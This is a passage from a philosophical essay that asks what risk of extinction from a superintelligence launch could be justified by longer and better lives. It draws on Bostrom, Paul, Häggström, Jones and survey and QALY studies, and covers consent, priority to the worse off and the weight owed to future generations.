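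Bostrom and Ord propose a test for the bias. If someone thinks that increasing some quantity would be bad and that decreasing it would also be bad, they need to explain why the present amount happens to be just right, since most possible amounts are not. The President's Council on Bioethics, which advised the American government, came close to applying this test to lifespan in 2003. It raised possible problems with much longer lives and wondered whether people already lived too long. It then said that it would not favour shorter lives, and soon dropped the subject. Bostrom and Ord object that if the council thought both longer and shorter lives would be worse, it should have explained why it preferred the present length.

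A second version of the test accounts for the disruption that change itself can bring. In this version, a pollutant is about to shorten everyone's healthy life, and a treatment to slow ageing would exactly make up for the loss. Nearly everyone would take the treatment. Years later the pollutant disappears, and people can expect to live longer than they ever did. If they shouldn't then take up heavy smoking to get back to the old lifespan, it is hard to see why they should have refused the treatment had there never been a pollutant.

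This is a good argument against anyone who says that people already live for the best length of time, but a weaker one against an appeal to attachment. Bostrom and Ord allow that the students may have grown fond of their mugs, in which case keeping them was not a mistake. They set this possibility aside because they are asking what is good overall, and anyone judging that should disregard personal attachments. But what would be good for the woman depends partly on what she is attached to.

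To apply the test to her, suppose she already lived in the year 2300, among friends she had known for two centuries, and someone offered to return her to her old life with forty years to go. She would probably refuse that too. A bias would explain both refusals, but so would love, because each move would take her away from people she cares about. Her second refusal does suggest that she would form new attachments, and so that her grief for the old ones would not last for most of a long life.

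The test also works best on one quantity at a time, and on small changes. Bostrom and Ord say in a footnote that its results are less definite when the change is very large, because a large move along a scale may go past the best point. An extra year of life or a slightly better memory passes the test easily, but a transition that changed people's minds, work and relationships within a decade would be too large a change to assess this way. Even a clear result shows only that more would be better, and the break-even rule depends on how much better.

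### Choosing what one cannot imagine

The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that for some experiences, nobody can know beforehand what they will be like or whether they will enjoy them. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives Paul's example of durian. Hearing that the fruit smells of dead rats doesn't tell you what it is like to eat, or whether you would enjoy it. Becoming a parent teaches people something they couldn't have learned otherwise and changes what they care about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* entry reserves that term for experiences that do both.

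Paul argues that you can't rationally choose such an experience in the usual way, by comparing how good your life would be under each option. How good a life would be depends partly on what it would be like to live it, and you can't know that until you have lived it, even if other people describe it to you. You therefore have no value to put into the comparison.

Sebo and Paul (2019), in *Effective altruism and transformative experience*, add that if you can foresee that a choice will change what you want, it is unclear whether you should choose by your present wants alone or also by your later ones. Suppose the woman would now rate the new life half as good as her own, but would rate it ten times as good once she was living it. If it lasted no longer than her present life, her break-even risk would be zero by her present standards and 90% by her later ones.

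A person's standards before and after the transition could both mislead her about whether her life had improved. Her present standards may be too narrow, as a child's are for judging romance. But her later approval would be worthless as evidence if the transition itself caused people to approve of it. If a drug made prisoners love their cells, their approval wouldn't show that prison was good for them. Her later approval should count for more if she could explain it by something other than the change itself, such as a friendship or a discovery, and if she was still able to disapprove.

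One of Paul's examples is the choice to become a vampire. Someone making that choice can at least ask existing vampires what it is like, but the woman has no one to ask. According to Bykvist (2015), a review of Paul's book *Transformative Experience*, Paul thinks such a choice can be rational if you value finding out what the new life is like, whether it turns out good or bad. The value of finding out might justify trying durian, but it would justify very little risk of death. If it were worth one good year to the woman, and the new life were otherwise as good and as long as the old one, she should accept a risk of about 2.4%.

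In *Transformative Choices*, Chang argues that choices like Paul's, in which a later experience changes the person who chose, pose no problem for standard theories of rational choice. One reason to agree is that those theories were made for people who don't know how things will turn out. The woman can assign probabilities to the new life being worse than her own or much better, and work out the average. Treating its extra value as zero because she can't know it would also be a guess, and a more precise one than her uncertainty supports.

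For example, suppose she thinks a year of the new life is equally likely to be half as good as a year now, just as good, twice as good or ten times as good. On average it is about 3.4 times as good, so she should accept a risk of up to 70% for it, even if she gains no extra years. She should average the values before working out the threshold. If she worked out a threshold for each guess and averaged those, counting the threshold for the worst guess as zero, she would get 35%, which is too low.

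Nobody has measured these probabilities, though. If her highest guess were three times as good instead of ten times, the threshold would fall from 70% to 38%. Paul's argument explains why two sensible people could disagree this much with no way to settle it beforehand, but it doesn't show that the expected gain is zero.

Much of the long life would be familiar, because most adults know what a healthy year at thirty is like. If medicine gave the woman forty more such years, she could judge them about as well as she judges next year. Those years alone would justify a risk of nearly 50% if she valued later years as much as earlier ones. Paul's doubt applies to the minds and pleasures that nobody has had, and the very high quality ratios depend on these.

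She might also be able to try those enhancements out. Suppose that one has an even chance of making her life three times as good or a fifth as good. If she can't undo it, the average is 1.6 times as good as now. If she can undo it when it makes her life worse, the average is 2, ignoring the time she spends finding out. Being able to go back raises the break-even risk for better years alone from 38% to 50%. But she could reverse only the changes to herself, not the arrival of superintelligence, and after the change she might no longer want to go back.

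### When two lives resist comparison

Bostrom allows that some lives are so different that it might be impossible to compare their value, even for someone who knew everything about both. He argues only that posthuman lives could be better, so he needs only some pairs of lives to be comparable. The break-even rule also requires a ratio between the values of the two lives.

One way to check whether two lives are comparable is to improve one slightly and see whether it then seems better than the other. A happy life as a country doctor may seem neither better nor worse than a happy life spent in some art that only posthumans can appreciate. If the two are exactly equal, one more good week should make the doctor's life the better one. If it still doesn't seem better, the lives were not equal, and perhaps no exact ratio between their values exists.

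In that case the woman has a range of break-even risks. If any ratio from 1 to 4 is defensible, and the new life is no longer than the old one, the range runs from 0% to 75%. Neither accepting nor refusing a risk within that range would be a clear mistake. If the new life lasts 1,400 years and the same ratios apply, the range narrows to between 97% and 99%. If she could live those years much as she lives now, she could compare that life with her current one, whether or not she could compare the stranger lives.

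### Which doubts lower the threshold

Her link to a later self can't be stronger than 100%, so if she starts by assuming a full link, doubt about it can only shrink her stake in the new life. This lowers her threshold unless her stake in her present life shrinks by at least the same proportion. The new life could be better or worse than her best guess, so doubt about its quality widens the range of reasonable answers without necessarily moving the middle. Such doubt can even raise her threshold. If the true value is equally likely to be double or half her best guess, the average is 1.25 times the guess.

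The table works out both kinds of doubt for two prizes, one that only lengthens her life and one that only makes it better.

| Doubt | 1,400 years, same quality | Forty years, twice as good |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 50% |
| A sudden change halves her stake in the new life | 94% | 0% |
| Links fade by 1% a year, with or without a launch | 69% | 50% |
| Grief makes the first ten years worthless | 97% | 33% |
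| Quality could be half or double her guess | 98% | 60% |

Fading links to her future self weaken the case for a longer life the most. They don't weaken the case for a better life, because they reduce her stake in forty years equally whether those years are ordinary or wonderful. A sudden change, by contrast, barely affects the threshold when she stands to gain many centuries, but it can eliminate the case for a short and wonderful life.

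If she expects the long life and puts the risk of a launch at 20%, she should accept on every row, so she can decide without settling the philosophy of survival. At 80%, the answer depends on how fast her links would fade, and asking whether people could keep their memories and set their own pace of change would help her more than imagining utopia in more detail. If she expects better years but no extra ones, even a 20% risk could be too high, and she should first find out how suddenly the new life would change her.

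## What people's choices and answers show about the value of more life

The woman's threshold for the same 1,400 years can be 37% or 93%, depending on how quickly extra years lose their value to her. We can partly check how quickly that happens, because people already trade money and health against the risk of death, and researchers have asked thousands of people how long they would like to live. But most of this evidence concerns gains far smaller than those AI might bring.

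### The price of a small risk

Jones's $10 million is an estimate of the value of a statistical life. Economists usually estimate this value from small risks, for example by comparing wages in safer and more dangerous jobs. Suppose 10,000 workers each want an extra $1,000 a year to do a job that kills one in 10,000 workers a year. Together they want an extra $10 million a year, and on average one of them dies each year, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million.

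One of these workers might not accept a 50% risk of death for $5 million, because the more likely she is to die, the less likely she is to spend the money, and if she survives, each further dollar adds less to her life. The table uses Jones's formulas to show how many times her current consumption the woman would need, for the rest of her life, to make up for a one-time risk of death. The second column scales up the compensation for a small risk in proportion to the size of the risk.

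| Risk of death | Scaled up from small risks | Log utility | Curvature of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.0006 | 1.0006 | 1.0006 |
| 1% | 1.06 | 1.06 | 1.06 |
| 10% | 1.6 | 1.9 | 3 |
| 14% | 1.8 | 2.7 | 43 |
| 50% | 4 | 403 | no amount is enough |

The three columns are the same at the risks workers actually face. So we can't use a study of wages at a single income level to determine which curve is right, even though the curves give very different answers for a 50% risk.

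The $10 million figure is also weak evidence about the value of very long lives, because it measures what people would pay to protect the years they already expect. Jones spreads it evenly over forty years, which leaves the value of a two-hundredth year of life unknown.

### Gambles with years of life

Health economists ask about large risks directly. In a standard gamble, a respondent chooses between a certain outcome and a treatment that might kill them, and the researcher changes the odds until the respondent finds the two options equally good. If someone in poor health would accept up to a 20% risk of death for a complete cure, their present health has a weight of 0.8, on a scale where death is 0 and full health is 1.

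Researchers can use the same method to value years of life. *The Validity of QALYs under Non-Expected Utility* (Bleichrodt and Pinto, 2005) cites a study of testicular cancer patients. The median patient was indifferent between four certain years in good health and a treatment with a 50% chance of ten years in good health and a 50% chance of death. If he had valued each year equally, he would have accepted a risk of death of up to 60%. His limit of 50% fits an exponent of about 0.76, close to Bostrom's 0.74.

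But people also misjudge probabilities. If the patients treated a 50% chance as though it were 40%, their answers would be consistent with valuing life in exact proportion to its length in years. Bleichrodt and Pinto therefore designed an experiment in which such a mistake wouldn't affect the result.

In one interview study, 51 economics students in Barcelona each imagined having one of two equally likely diseases, A or B, and choosing a treatment before finding out which. One treatment gave 55 years in good health if the disease was A, but none if it was B. The other gave 45 years with A and a smaller number with B, which the student set so that the two treatments seemed equally good. The median answer was 2.3 years, which means that gaining 2.3 years instead of dying at once made up for losing ten of the 55 years.

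The researchers then changed the first treatment so that, with disease B, it gave the number of years the student had just answered, and asked how many years the second would now need. They repeated this until they had six answers, with medians of 2.3, 5.1, 8.2, 12.3, 17.3 and 22.6 years. Each step makes up for the same ten-year loss, so each is worth the same to the student. But the steps grow from 2.3 years to 5.3, so later years add less value. About 59% of the students showed this pattern, while about a quarter valued all the years equally.

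The average exponent for years in good health was 0.74, the source of Bostrom's curvature of 0.26. But a curve that levels off at a ceiling fitted the students' answers about as well. The table compares the two curves using Bleichrodt and Pinto's average estimates, with the value of 22.6 years set to 1. The levelling curve is roughly 1 − exp(−T/22), rescaled.

| Years in good health | Students' median answers | Power curve, T^0.74 | Levelling curve |
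|---|---|---|---|
| 5.1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| 12.3 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| 22.6 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 40 | not measured | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| 1,400 | not measured | 21 | 1.6 |

The two curves are almost identical up to 22.6 years, but at 1,400 years the power curve is about thirteen times as high as the levelling curve. The power curve gives the woman a break-even risk of 93%. The levelling curve gives 16% if she would otherwise live exactly forty more years, or about a third if forty years is only the average she could expect. More questions might have shown which curve fits better, since the power curve predicts a ninth answer of about 39 years and the levelling curve predicts about 73.

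Bostrom does check his results with a levelling curve, but his rises over 250 years instead of the 22 that fit the students, which makes his check much less cautious. He chose 250 so that the curve would match the power curve at about the size of the prize he expected.

Some evidence favours the power curve. Abellán Perpiñán, Pinto Prades and colleagues surveyed two random samples of Spanish adults for *A Test of the Predictive Validity of Non-linear QALY Models*, a working paper later published as *Towards a better QALY model* (2006). The first group, of 977 people, used the time trade-off to value 43 health states, each lasting ten years. The second, of 300 people, compared a year in one of these states with a year split between full health and the worst state, each followed by nine years of full health.

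If every year had been worth the same, the first group's answers should have predicted the second's, but they didn't for 34 of the 41 states tested. With an exponent of 0.65, the predictions failed for only nine states, while a levelling curve did little better than assuming that all years were equal. But these results are a weak basis for choosing a curve to value the year 2900, because respondents were considering ten years of life and their options differed only in the first year.

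The time trade-off involves no gamble, so Abellán Perpiñán and colleagues conclude that the curvature they found doesn't reflect a dislike of risk. They can't tell whether later years count for less because people have already had many years or because people are impatient. Bostrom applies a similar curve to years he has already discounted at 3%, so he may be counting impatience twice. Without the discount, his threshold for a long life of unchanged quality would rise from 35% to 93%.

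The exponent also varies with the unit of time used in the question. *Quality-Adjusted Life-Years without Constant Proportionality* reports an exponent of 0.65 when the questions gave lifespans in years, 0.54 for months, 0.51 for weeks and 0.40 for days. Either the choice of unit affects people's answers, or short and long spans follow different curves. The overall estimate, 0.415, would lower the woman's threshold for 1,400 years to 77%.

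### What patients over eighty would trade

Many of the students were probably about sixty years away from old age, while the hospital patients Bostrom cites against the full-cup view were already over eighty. Tsevat, Dawson and colleagues (1998) report in *Health values of hospitalized patients 80 years or older* that these patients, on average, valued a year in their current health as much as 9.7 months in excellent health. A year in excellent health would therefore be about 1.24 times as good as a year in their current health.

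Answers varied widely around this average. Most of the patients would give up a month or less of a year to be in excellent health, but 6% would rather have had two weeks or less in excellent health than a year in their current health. Few of the patients were well. "Long Life Rates Over Health, Aged Say," in the *Los Angeles Times*, reports that 21% were in pain at least half the time, and fewer than a third rated their quality of life as excellent or very good. Tsevat thought they might have adapted to their illnesses. The study left out people in hospice or psychiatric care and those who couldn't understand the question, so it may have missed many of the patients who would have given up the most time.

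The researchers also surveyed about 300 relatives and others who might have to make decisions for the patients. A fifth of them overestimated by at least three months how much of the year the patient would give up. Even people who knew a patient well could badly underestimate how much that patient wanted to live.

Older people outside hospital seem to have been more willing than hospital patients to trade length of life for better health. *Trading years for perfect health* (Ayalon and King-Kallimanis, 2010) analysed answers from a national sample of older Americans, who valued ten years in imperfect health as much as 6.86 years in perfect health. If each year counts equally, perfect health would justify a 31% risk of death for them, compared with 19% for the average hospital patient. Part of the difference may come from the questions, since giving up three of ten years may seem easier than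 giving up three of the next twelve months.

Bostrom is right that such answers count against the strict full-cup view. They are much weaker evidence about the value of living for centuries, because a patient who wanted exactly five more years would also refuse to give up a month of the next year.

### How long people say they want to live

When researchers ask people how long they want to live, most choose an age not far beyond what people reach now. In Pew Research Center's *On average, Americans want to live until they're 91* (2025), 8,750 American adults surveyed in September 2025 gave an average answer of 91, and 29% wanted to reach 100. The question didn't mention health. The questionnaire also accepted no answer above 200, so someone who wanted to live 1,400 years could enter at most 200.

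Pew Research Center's *Living to 120 and Beyond* surveyed 2,012 Americans in 2013 about treatments that would slow ageing and let people live to at least 120. Of those surveyed, 56% said they would refuse the treatments, though 68% thought most other people would accept them. The question deliberately didn't specify how healthy people would be at 120, so many respondents may have pictured forty extra years of frailty.

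Donner, Fortney and colleagues (2016) tested this explanation in *Great Desire for Extended Life and Health amongst the American Public*. They asked 1,000 Americans to choose between living to 85, to 120, to 150 or indefinitely. When the researchers promised a youthful mind or a youthful body but not both, about 65% chose 85. When they promised both, about 80% chose 120 or more, and 42% of the whole sample wanted to live indefinitely. In a second survey, of 1,500 people, guaranteeing health raised the share who wanted to reach at least 120 from 57% to 74%.

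Other surveys suggest that even a promise of good health may not make most people want a much longer life. Rosenthal, Wang and colleagues asked 2,003 adults in Singapore how long they would want to live if they could stay in optimal physical and mental health forever (*Life aspirations, risk-benefit perceptions, and public acceptance of candidate gerotherapeutic medications*, 2026). About 65% chose an age between 60 and 90, and only about 8% wanted more than 120 years. In Public Policy Polling's *National Survey Results* (2025), published by a group that campaigns for longevity research, only 17% of 755 American voters wanted to live past 100, even when promised good health for themselves and their loved ones.

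Culture may explain part of the difference between Singapore and America, but the two American results also conflict. One reason could be that Donner and colleagues offered no option between 85 and 120, so someone who hoped for a healthy 105 might have chosen 120. That can't explain the 42% who wanted no limit. Respondents may also imagine something different when promised youth than when promised good health, which they could take to mean being fit for a ninety-year-old.

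The word "forever" puts some people off a longer life. In a survey of about 900 American adults reported by Futurism, 33% said they would take a pill that let them live forever at their current age, 42% said they wouldn't, and the rest were unsure. Yet 61% of the 1,000 Americans surveyed in *Exclusive Survey Shows What Americans Would Give Up for a Longer Life* (McKeever, 2026) would stop their biological age at a chosen year if they could. Some people may want to stay young but dislike the idea of a life they could never leave. That objection wouldn't apply to a longer life they were free to end.

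People's answers are also sometimes inconsistent. In *Swiss public attitudes to human cryopreservation*, respondents could choose several options, and slightly more chose to live indefinitely than chose another hundred youthful years, although anyone who wants to live indefinitely would presumably also want those hundred years.

If we took the answers literally, they would produce very different break-even risks. Suppose three people aged forty would otherwise die at eighty, and each values every year equally up to the age they name and not at all after it. The break-even risk is 22% for someone who wants to reach 91, 50% for someone who wants to reach 120, and 97% for someone who wants to live indefinitely and would have a life expectancy of 1,400 years.

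But the age people at forty say they want to reach may be a poor guide to what they will want at ninety. In McKeever's survey, 64% would accept a shorter life if it freed them from physical and mental decline, whereas most of the hospital patients, who had already declined, would give up little time to be well again. Like the patients' relatives, the people in McKeever's survey may overestimate how much time someone in poor health would trade for better health.

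Respondents also had trouble judging what extra years were worth to them. Only a third would give up alcohol forever in exchange for ten more healthy years, and nearly a fifth wouldn't give up anything on the list. Someone with forty years left who valued the extra ten as much as the rest should accept up to a 20% risk of immediate death to get them, which is a far greater sacrifice than giving up alcohol. Some of those who didn't choose alcohol presumably don't drink, and others may care little about years that far away. Even so, the answers suggest that many people have never seriously considered what a longer life would be worth to them.

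### Income and happiness

Studies of income and happiness test more directly whether extra money eventually stops making people happier. In 2010 Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton found that Americans' day-to-day happiness stopped rising once household income passed about $75,000, although their overall ratings of their lives kept going up. In 2021 Matthew Killingsworth found no such plateau among 33,391 employed Americans who reported their feelings on their phones at random moments. Killingsworth and Kahneman then worked with Barbara Mellers to resolve the disagreement, and concluded in 2023 that happiness levelled off at around $100,000 only for roughly the unhappiest fifth of people.

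For most people, each doubling of income went with about the same rise in happiness. This resembles log utility, which has no ceiling and under which a one-in-three risk of extinction was acceptable in Jones's model. But typical happiness was only about five points higher on a 100-point scale at $250,000 than at $15,000, or a little over one point for each doubling. If the trend continued, becoming 55 times as rich would add about seven points. Some of the difference may also exist because happier people earn more.

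To turn seven points into a break-even risk, we need to know the zero point, the score that represents a life no better than being dead. Suppose the woman now scores 70. If the zero point is 0, seven more points would make her life 1.1 times as good and justify a 9% risk. If the zero point is 50, they would make her life 1.35 times as good and justify a 26% risk. We can't tell from the data which zero point is right, or whether each point on the scale is worth the same.

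A happiness scale also can't show that happiness has no limit. Someone who scores 95 out of 100 can report at most five more points, however much better she feels. After a year in utopia, she might decide that her earlier score should have been 20.

### The risk people would accept from AI

A survey could test the break-even rule by asking people what chance of extinction they would accept for the benefits of AI. Surveys about AI risk usually ask instead how likely a catastrophe is. For example, Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed people who attended a Harvard talk on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Among the 89 who answered both before and after the talk, the median estimate of the risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from about 50% to 70%.

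The audience had chosen to attend a talk on the subject, so their estimates don't represent the public's. Even estimates from a representative sample wouldn't show what risk people would accept. Someone who puts the risk at 20% might accept 50%, while someone who puts it at 5% might refuse anything above 1%.

After the talk, 96% also agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. People can believe this and still accept a large risk, just as a patient who agrees to dangerous surgery still wants it to be as safe as possible. Haggstrom's prediction that ordinary people would refuse even a 1% risk for the chance to live to 1,000 therefore needs a different test.

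Researchers could adapt the standard gamble to measure how much people value a much longer life, by asking them to choose between the life they expect now and an AI launch that would either kill everyone or give everyone centuries of healthy life, and then varying the risk. They should also ask about a private treatment with the same odds that affects only the person who takes it. Someone who would accept a 30% risk from the treatment but only 1% from the launch may be thinking of her children, or of people who never agreed to the gamble, so her lower answer doesn't show that she places little value on a long life.

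### Gains outside human experience

This evidence is most useful for gains that resemble something people already know. If AI added ten healthy years or cured a painful illness, patients' and students' answers would give a reasonable idea of what that was worth, although the answers would still differ on the exact amount. Even for forty extra healthy years, the two curves that fit the students' answers give break-even risks of 14% and 40%.

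The experiments barely narrow the choice of curve for lives lasting centuries. Researchers could narrow it further with better questions, for example by asking people to compare 200 years of life with 400 and checking whether their answers stayed the same a month later. But this would measure how people feel now about years they have never lived, and the relatives of the hospital patients show how wrong such guesses can be. If medicine ever kept enough people healthy to 110, it would help more to ask them how much they would trade for another ten years.

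Surveys would not be enough to value minds and pleasures that nobody has had. The quality weights in health economics stop at full health, and any survey that tries to go further faces Paul's point that people cannot know what a transformative experience is like until they have it. Respondents could say how much risk they would take for a life a hundred times as good as their own, but the researcher would have chosen that number, so their answers would not show how much better such a life could be.

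## Whether one person's prudence can justify a risk to everyone

The woman can't take this gamble alone, however much a long life is worth to her, because a launch would put her mother, her children and eight billion strangers at the same risk. Even if all of them thought only of themselves, they would disagree about when to launch.

### Who gains from speed

Suppose a launch today would be 50% likely to kill everyone, and safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. The table shows the chance of living to see a successful launch for an eighty-year-old whose yearly risk of death stays at 6% and for a thirty-year-old American whose yearly risk starts at 0.13% and doubles every eight years.

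| Launch | Eighty-year-old | Thirty-year-old |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 50% | 50% |
| In 3 years | 53% | 63% |
| In 9.5 years | 46% | 80% |
| In 20 years | 28% | 88% |

Of these dates, three years from now is best for the older person and twenty years is best for the younger one. Moving the launch from three years to twenty lowers the older person's chance by about 25 percentage points and raises the younger person's by about the same amount. The sum of their chances is highest if the launch is in nine and a half years, a date neither would choose.

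Illness, like old age, makes an early launch more attractive, and so does poverty, mainly for impatient people. Jones adds that extra consumption loses its value faster for some people than for others, so even two people with the same income could disagree about the gamble.

### Priority to the worse off

Prioritarians hold that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is worse off. This is a separate claim from saying that a poor person usually benefits more from $100 than a rich one does. Bostrom imagines a rich person who has run out of cash and needs a taxi home, and who would therefore benefit from the $100 as much as a poor person would. A prioritarian would still rather give it to the poor person.

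Bostrom argues that this priority favours an earlier launch. People who are badly off have less to lose and more to gain, and the old and the sick are less able to wait for better odds. In the example above, counting the eighty-year-old's chances twice would shorten the best wait before launch from nine and a half years to six and a half. Her chance of seeing a successful launch would rise from 46% to 51%, and the thirty-year-old's would fall from 80% to 74%.

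The poor wouldn't necessarily prefer a later date, even though poor countries have younger populations. Life expectancy at birth is over 25 years higher in the richest countries than in the poorest. Bostrom says that this gap shrinks when we compare the years people have left, but doesn't close.

The argument also depends on whether the old are worse off than the young. The old are worse off if we count the years people have left, but the young are worse off if we count the years they have already lived, which favours delay. Bostrom rejects this second measure with an example. A ten-year-old and a twenty-year-old will both die at thirty unless they are treated, and there is only one dose, which would let whoever gets it live to fifty. He doubts that the ten-year-old has a stronger claim to it just because she has lived for less time.

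He finds it more plausible to compare whole lifespans, which would give the two equal claims. In rich countries this measure still favours speed, because today's children will benefit from decades of medical progress and can expect longer lives than people now in middle age. People of about eighty have the shortest expected total lives. In poor countries the result is less clear, because many children die young. The full-cup view holds that years after about seventy add little. This would reverse the argument, since the old have already had their share and the young could lose theirs.

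But these comparisons rank people by how long they would live without a launch. If a launch fails, a ten-year-old will have lived only ten years, far less than people who die of old age during a delay. A prioritarian who looks at how lives actually turn out would therefore give the most weight to the children a failed launch would kill. Bostrom raises a similar danger for the full-cup view, but it also applies when we compare whole lifespans. So priority to the worse off supports speed only if it goes to people with poor prospects now rather than to those who would end up with the shortest lives.

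### People who have not agreed

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), the mathematician Olle Häggström imagines sitting in a taxi with two close relatives as a bridge begins to open. The driver asks whether to try jumping the gap, which would save five minutes at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse. Häggström points out that the driver at least asked, whereas AI companies have asked almost nobody.

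The jump is a bad bet partly because five minutes is a small gain. If the driver were taking the passengers to a hospital that could give them centuries of life, they might well agree to the jump. He should still ask them, because being right about what is good for someone doesn't usually entitle you to risk their life.

In medicine, patients accept risks through informed consent, which is hard to extend to a whole planet. Häggström says hardly any large project could go ahead if every person had a veto. Without such a veto, some people will face the risk without having agreed to it. He therefore asks for democratic consent, given in elections where AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. In his later essay on Bostrom's paper, he says a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence, and he calls it shockingly elitist that Bostrom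 never mentions consent.

Bostrom answered a similar complaint from a reader by comparing his analysis to working out the trade-offs of surgery for a heart patient, who still makes the final decision. He also expects that the process that settles the matter won't be fully legitimate, so he thinks it's useful for people to know which outcome to push for. This is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it doesn't give a company permission to act on the result.

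A majority vote would be better than a company's private decision, but more than a quarter of the people alive are children, who can't vote and who would often do better with a later launch. Voters would also need to know what they were agreeing to. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said that he would accept a 2% risk of extinction from AI, a limit he calls his Faust parameter. Häggström warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately, because if every release carried a 2% risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 of them.

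Some supporters of faster development reply that a ban would also impose a risk of death on people who hadn't agreed to it. If a gunman stopped a surgeon from operating, the patient could reasonably say the gunman had harmed him. Opponents answer that disease, rather than the ban, kills the people who die during a delay, and that nobody holds a scientist liable for retiring a year before finding a cure.

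The surgeon example shows that preventing a rescue can be wrong, but it leaves out the danger to everyone else. A ban on superintelligence is more like stopping a surgeon whose equipment might blow up the hospital. The patient loses something important, but the people in the other wards still have a strong claim not to die for his benefit. That claim weakens as the risk to them falls, or if they too stand to gain from the operation.

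### Caring about children and parents

Almost everyone cares about other people too. Grandparents may want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, but young people have a reason to want it sooner because they love their parents and grandparents. Bostrom expects the two effects to roughly cancel out.

People's concerns for one another may cancel out on average and still bring their preferred dates closer together. If the eighty-year-old and the thirty-year-old each cared about the other's chances as much as their own, both would choose to wait nine and a half years. Many parents would probably give up more for their children than they would want their children to give up for them, which would move the date later.

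Parents might also object to the gamble itself. By the same arithmetic that gives the woman 97%, a child with seventy years ahead would break even at a 95% risk of death for a chance at 1,400 years of life. Few parents would give a healthy child a treatment with even a 50% risk of death. Some of them may be misjudging what is good for the child, but others may think that when they choose for someone else, they should protect what that person already has before gambling on something better.

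Häggström objects more broadly that Bostrom counts people's well-being and mostly ignores their other preferences. Häggström is one of the existing people the calculation covers, but it leaves out his concern for future generations. He considers it paternalistic to reply that people are confused and that their true preferences are the ones Bostrom models. He doesn't favour paternalism that accepts a 95% risk of killing everyone to give people a chance of very long lives.

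### What future people would lose

For one person, a 10% chance that everyone dies is no worse than a certainty that a random tenth of the population dies. Jones treats the two as equivalent in his models, but acknowledges that many people feel extinction is worse and that allowing for this could lower the acceptable risk. The obvious reason is that if only a tenth of the population died, there would still be children and grandchildren.

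One critic of Bostrom's 2026 paper expects that almost any politician would call it a catastrophe if everyone became infertile tomorrow but otherwise lived out a happy life. This is hard to explain on the person-affecting view, which counts only the welfare of existing people. On that view, their grief and the trouble of growing old without younger workers would be bad, but the end of humanity itself would not.

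The best-known argument for giving the future enormous weight comes from Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*. He estimates that our local supercluster of galaxies has about 10^13 stars and supposes that each could support ten billion people. Every second of delay in settling it then loses over ten trillion possible lives. Bostrom still concludes that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than speed, because galaxies last for billions of years. Even a long delay uses up only a tiny fraction of that time, whereas extinction loses all of it. If the future would last a billion years, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of about ten million years, or one percent of that time.

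The same cut in risk is worth far less to people alive now. If it lowered a 50% risk to 49%, and 0.76% of them died each year, it would justify a delay of only about two and a half years. People who hold the two views can agree on every fact about AI and still differ by a factor of about four million on how long a delay is justified to reduce the risk by one percentage point.

Bostrom already saw in 2003 that a person-affecting view leads to a different conclusion. If nobody now alive could benefit from settling space, each person would lose about forty years of life on average in an extinction, a disaster roughly comparable to world poverty. But if there was even a 1% chance that some people now alive would live to benefit, they could gain so much that speed would matter a great deal. A person-affecting utilitarian would then have to balance the risk of extinction against the risk of dying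 of old age first. Bostrom's 2026 paper works out that balance in detail, so the paper is less of a reversal than it may seem.

He also explains why this view gives so little protection to future people. Large decisions change who meets whom and when they have children, so a launch in 2030 and a launch in 2050 would lead to different people being born. Hardly anyone born later could say the earlier launch had made them worse off, because they wouldn't have existed without it.

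Jones finds that caring more about the future can raise the acceptable risk if AI lengthens lives. If the curvature is 2 and AI makes consumption infinite, giving the future much more weight lowers the maximum risk his planner would accept from 7% to 3%. But if AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the maximum from 30% to 91%, because all later generations would live longer too. In a simpler version, the same number of people are born every year, and AI doubles their lifespans. This doubles the total amount of life, so the planner should accept up to a 50% risk of extinction.

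This result holds only if the choice is now or never. If people could launch a much safer system a century later, the generations after that would lose very little by the wait, because they would still get their longer lives, and they would be far more likely to exist.

### The case for people alive now

Matthew Barnett, who favours faster AI development, thinks arguments like the one in "Astronomical Waste" give living people far too little weight. If we count 10^23 possible people as much as living people, the eight billion alive now barely affect the total. People who share this objection say no acceptable morality could treat the deaths of everyone's parents as negligible because of guesses about what might happen in millions of years.

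Barnett also denies that an AI takeover would be like an asteroid strike. An asteroid would end civilisation, but AI systems that replaced humanity might build one of their own. If those systems were conscious and had good lives, very little might be lost by the standards of a utilitarian who counts all minds equally. Barnett suspects that people who want to delay AI on utilitarian grounds are really relying on a preference for the human species. He compares a takeover to each generation dying and leaving the world to the next.

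The comparison with generations is weak, because parents usually choose to have children and aren't killed by them. Barnett agrees that an AI takeover would be a moral disaster for the people it killed. His point about asteroids is better, since the value of a future run by AI might not be zero. But nobody knows whether such systems would be conscious or what they would want, which is a reason to learn more before making a choice we can't undo.

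Defenders of Bostrom's paper add that people rarely behave as though the distant future mattered most to them. Birth rates are falling, most political arguments are about the living, and survey respondents don't rate extinction as uniquely bad when asked plainly. Critics point to climate policy and the storage of nuclear waste for centuries as counterexamples. Both sides have good evidence, because they are answering different questions. People seem to care less about all future generations than about their own families, but they may still care about future generations to some degree.

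Counting only people alive now doesn't automatically favor faster development. Barnett suggests that acceleration makes sense for people who put the risk of extinction below about 15%. For someone who puts it at 15%, with 0.76% of people dying each year, a year's delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk by about two-thirds of a percentage point. Someone who thought safety researchers could achieve that in a year could reject everything in "Astronomical Waste" and still want to wait.

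### A generation's interest against all later ones

One reader objected that the reasoning in Bostrom's paper would have led earlier generations to gamble humanity's survival on slim hopes of immortality. Suppose that each generation since 1500 had a one in a thousand chance of finding an elixir that gave everyone 1,400 years of life, and that people otherwise had forty years left. Under the break-even rule, each generation should have accepted up to a 3.3% risk of extinction for that chance. After twenty generations had taken that risk, humanity would have had only about a 51% chance of surviving.

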